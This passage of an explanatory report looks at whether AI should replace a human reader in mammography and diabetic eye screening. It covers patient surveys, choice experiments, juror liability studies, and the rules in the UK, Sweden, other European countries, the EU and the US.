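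The American figure is weak evidence that women would accept AI in place of a human reader. A single radiologist normally reads an American mammogram, so those women were approving an extra check. In the clinic survey, 66% of respondents would prefer a radiologist even if AI proved more accurate, so better accuracy figures alone may not change their minds.

Attitudes also differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* notes that women in a Swedish study strongly supported even fully autonomous reading, though they trusted a doctor working with AI most. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most of the Serbian women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

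### What women would give up for a second human reader

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between imagined programmes that differ in several ways at once, so they have to make trade-offs that a survey question about approval doesn't require. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) gave ten such choices to 802 Australians eligible for screening. The programmes differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, who owned it, which women its training data represented, how personal data was used, and how long results took.

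The researchers estimated a weight for each feature from the answers. The difference between two programmes' total weights predicts how often people choose one over the other. The last column of the table applies that formula to compare each reading arrangement with two radiologists who can both see the AI's results, when the programmes are otherwise identical.

| Who reads the images | Weight | Predicted share choosing it |
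|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI | −0.30 | 43% |
| AI first, with radiologists reading only images not at very low risk | −0.63 | 35% |
| AI alone | −1.15 | 24% |

The middle option, which Pearce and colleagues call triage, is a form of rule-out because no human reads the very-low-risk images. Women disliked it about twice as much as replacing one reader with AI.

Australian women would accept one radiologist and AI if results came 10 days sooner. For rule-out, they wanted results 21 days sooner, which is impossible because they now wait only about two weeks. A foreign company profiting from the AI had a preference weight of −0.84 compared with ownership by the health department, nearly three times the effect of losing one human reader.

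These averages combine groups with very different views. About 40% of the women cared mainly about accuracy and had no clear objection even to AI alone, 42% strongly opposed AI, and 18% had milder concerns.

Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and breast screening* that women in a second Australian experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, preferred one radiologist with AI to two radiologists without it. This is consistent with the first experiment, in which the two radiologists had AI's help. Women in both experiments seem to want AI involved and to value a second human as well.

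### What people with diabetes and screening staff say

Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, surveyed 1,577 people with diabetes and 262 staff of the English eye screening programme. Of the patients, 67% were comfortable with AI-assisted assessment and 56% would trust its results. But 81% wanted health professionals to remain responsible for the final outcome, and 44% preferred human-led screening even if they had to wait longer.

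The 67% isn't evidence that respondents approve of software doing the first grading, because the survey described the AI as an assistive triage tool, not a full replacement for graders. Respondents may have pictured a person checking every result, but when software grades first, nobody sees most of the photographs it clears.

More patients than staff (58% against 32%) were confident that AI would work equally well across ages and ethnic groups. Staff had reason to be cautious, since one of the eight products compared in London missed more referable disease in Black patients than in White patients. Among staff, 71% agreed that AI could partly replace human grading, but the same proportion disagreed that it could replace it entirely.

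### From survey answers to attendance

Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against women's preferences could reduce screening participation by up to 22%. They based the estimate on hypothetical choices in a survey, and nobody has observed such a fall. Such surveys are better at ranking screening designs than at predicting who will attend.

Only 4.8% of the patients texted by the London eye programmes replied to the survey, and Willis and colleagues suspect that these were more at ease with technology than most. Many respondents also don't know how screening works now. In Pearce's sample, only 21% knew that two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. About one in nine of the English patients with diabetes believed that AI had already looked at their photographs, though the programme relies on human graders. Reading about AI's benefits made women in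 the experiment by Woode and colleagues more supportive and less likely to say they would avoid screening.

Patients' actual behaviour suggests they are more relaxed about AI, though the evidence is thin. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI at two London services, 43 women opted out of a study covering 10,878 examinations, or about 0.4%. But the AI had no influence on their care, so staying in meant only letting a study use their images. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* surveyed 298 Danish patients who had just had an AI-assisted eye test at their general practice. They were more willing to have that test again than to have screening led by an ophthalmologist, though they still expressed some distrust of AI. Convenience may explain this better than confidence in the software. Attendance figures from a programme that has removed a reader,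 as the Stockholm hospital has, would be better evidence.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

When AI is the second reader, arbitrators dismiss most of the flags that only the AI raises. Some of the women they clear will have cancer, and their records will show that the AI had flagged them.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might judge liability. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

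Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors the AI's false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) reduced the proportion who sided with the patient from half to a third. AJMC (2026) reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

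A radiologist sued for dismissing a cancer that the AI had flagged could cite the Stockholm trial, in which only 1% of the flags raised by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis. But in the London study by Warren and colleagues, the AI had correctly marked the tumour in about half of the women with cancer whose AI flags were overruled by arbitrators. If those decisions had been real, a jury could have seen an image with a box around the cancer, which may be more persuasive than a percentage.

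In a later study by the same researchers, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, a routine that is also safer for patients.

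An AI second reader fits that pattern fairly well. The first reader works without the AI's result, and arbitrators, who may be different people from the first reader, then look again. Both experiments used emergency or symptomatic cases, and participants decided alone, without a trial or jury discussion. The size of the effect in a screening case is therefore uncertain.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that doctors will stop disagreeing with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious for them, and that patients will have needless tests as a result. In Stockholm, recalling every woman whom only the AI had flagged would have more than doubled recalls. Fear of being sued could therefore eliminate the low recall rate that makes replacing a reader attractive.

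### Who answers when no doctor has read the image

When autonomous software clears an American patient who has retinopathy, the patient has no doctor to accuse of misreading the photograph. The patient could sue the clinic if it ignored the software's instructions, for example by not referring someone whose photographs the software could not grade. Otherwise, the patient would most likely sue the manufacturer.

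Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has held that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. The argument is that whoever knows the system's risks best, and can reduce them, should pay when it fails. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has defended the same principle. It suits autonomous software better than an AI second reader, because a clinic that uses autonomous software as instructed cannot check its results.

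But the policy is not law, and developers may not follow it. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC that he expects software companies to be "in a better position to immunize themselves from liability". A patient may also struggle to show that the product was defective, because a product can miss disease even when it is working correctly. In its main trial, IDx-DR missed about 13 of every 100 people with disease, and the regulator authorised it knowing that.

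Making developers liable would give them a reason to fix rare faults, but only those that somebody discovers and traces back to the photograph. The public may also not want developers to be solely responsible. Women in the experiment by Woode and colleagues did not, and about 52% of respondents in Pesapane's survey thought developers and radiologists should share responsibility for AI errors, which is not possible when autonomous software works without a radiologist.

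### What the rules allow in late 2026

The NHS requires both readers of a mammogram to be human, so an English service can replace one with AI only in research such as the EDITH trial. Kelly and colleagues also report a practical obstacle, because the national computer system required a reason for each recall and their AI did not provide one.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for reading mammograms. It set out the evidence in its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021), and in 2023 it sponsored a call for researchers to lead a prospective evaluation. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* states that the Aberdeen study helps to fill several of the gaps the committee identified. The study cannot fill the main gap in the evidence for replacing the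 second reader, because two people still read every mammogram there. The committee does not recommend automated grading in diabetic eye screening either.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* notes that the European Commission's breast cancer initiative suggests double reading over single reading. That advice compares two human readers with one, so it does not settle whether an AI can count as the second reader.

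#### Sweden's regional decision

*Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), from the regional council of Region Skåne in southern Sweden, recommends allowing one radiologist and an AI to read screening mammograms. The council had moderate confidence that this pair finds at least as many cancers as two radiologists, but could draw no conclusion about interval cancers. It gave the change a priority of 6 on a scale where 1 is most urgent.

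The council expected no savings, because a radiologist reads a mammogram so quickly that the AI costs more than the reading it replaces. The argument for buying it is that it frees scarce radiologists for other work. In making its recommendation, the council drew on two large Swedish studies, but the randomised one, MASAI, did not test AI as a replacement for the second reader.

In a companion opinion issued the same day, Region Skåne restricts the use of AI as the only first reader to research. The council judged that AI in this role would find fewer cancers than two radiologists, or at best the same number, and would save money only if it cost less than 10 kronor per woman, far below the market price.

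Other Swedish regions may follow. Gerald Lip, who leads a Scottish evaluation of AI in breast screening, said in an interview for Ireland's health service that Sweden was about to switch to one human reader plus AI (HSE, *The future of AI in breast screening*, 2026).

#### Other countries

Norway is waiting for its own trials. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, the first should have its main data by 30 November 2026, with follow-up until 2033. In that trial, an AI score above 9.8 sends a woman's images to a consensus meeting regardless of the radiologists' assessments. Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI for triage, while German centres use it to assist two radiologists.

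| Programme | Position | People who see a normal-looking image |
|---|---|---|
| England, breast | The NHS requires two human readers outside trials | Two |
| Germany, breast | AI assists both radiologists | Two |
| Norway, breast | Two radiologists read outside the trials | Two |
| Skåne, breast | The council accepts one radiologist and AI | One, where a clinic adopts this |
| Danish Capital Region, breast | AI decides who gets a second radiologist | Usually one |
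| England, diabetic eyes | Human graders read the photographs | Usually one |
| Scotland, diabetic eyes | Software does the first grading | Usually none |
| United States, diabetic eyes | Clinics may use autonomous systems | None, where a clinic uses one |

#### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include most medical imaging software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

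These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act does not require a person to read every image. A programme could argue that it oversees a rule-out system by rechecking samples and keeping the power to switch it off. Regulators would have to decide whether that is effective oversight when no reader would see an image that the system wrongly ruled out with high confidence. Citing the Act, Skåne's council has already told clinics that adopt AI to follow up its results systematically.

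### Whether to replace a reader now

Radiologists disagree about how best to use AI, even where it is popular. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists. Of these, 21 preferred replacing one of the two readers with AI, 14 preferred adding AI to double reading, six preferred using it for triage, two preferred AI alone, and four wanted no AI.

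The ScreenTrustCAD researchers in Stockholm think AI is ready to replace one reader. In 2023, AuntMinnie reported that Fredrik Strand, the trial's senior author, thought AI could now replace radiologists' readings as well as assist them. Karin Dembrower, another of the researchers, told Capio, the company that runs S:t Göran hospital, that replacing one reader was possible and suitable, after a risk analysis that covered ethics and law. Her best argument, in an article by the hospital, is that two radiologists tend to see the same things, so AI can find what both would miss.

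The trial supports that argument, but less strongly than Dembrower suggests in the same article, where she describes a nearly tenfold increase once AI was involved. The number of cancers found rose by only 4%. The tenfold figure appears to refer to recalled women, among whom those flagged by the AI and one radiologist were ten times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by the two radiologists. Dembrower told Healthcare in Europe in January 2026 that the interval cancer data and legal clarity were still to come.

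The EDITH investigators want a randomised comparison before the NHS changes its rules. According to the ISRCTN registry, they aim to measure cost-effectiveness as well as clinical results, and to learn how accuracy varies by product, X-ray machine and group of women. Their strongest argument is that results from one Stockholm hospital with experienced radiologists and a single AI product cannot show how AI would perform across Britain. Google's AI, for example, needed new thresholds within weeks of its introduction in London. The drawback is delay, because the companies will probably have replaced the software under test by the time the interval cancer results arrive.

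The MASAI researchers are also cautious, despite having the strongest trial results so far. In ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), Jessie Gommers, the final paper's first author, presents AI as support for clinicians, not a replacement. That is a fair reading of the trial, because a radiologist looked at every image.

The Royal College of Radiologists backs the EDITH trial and, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny*, has urged Britain to embrace AI. But the college does not expect the trial to solve the immediate staff shortage. In the college's *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, Katharine Halliday, then its president, said that AI had immense potential but carried major risks, and that expert oversight would be essential. The patient charity Breast Cancer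 Now also welcomes the research but wants the government to deal with fundamental problems in the screening programme first.

The College has an interest in the outcome because it represents the people AI would partly replace. But its point about staffing is sound, since reading screening mammograms is a small part of breast radiologists' work, and AI cannot perform biopsies or chair a consensus meeting. The best counterargument is that the long wait for results disappeared in Stockholm, which shows that AI can clear one hospital's backlog even if it does little for the national shortage. In Britain, though, the timing supports the College's case, because EDITH is due to keep recruiting until late 2029 and the College expects the shortage to worsen in the meantime.
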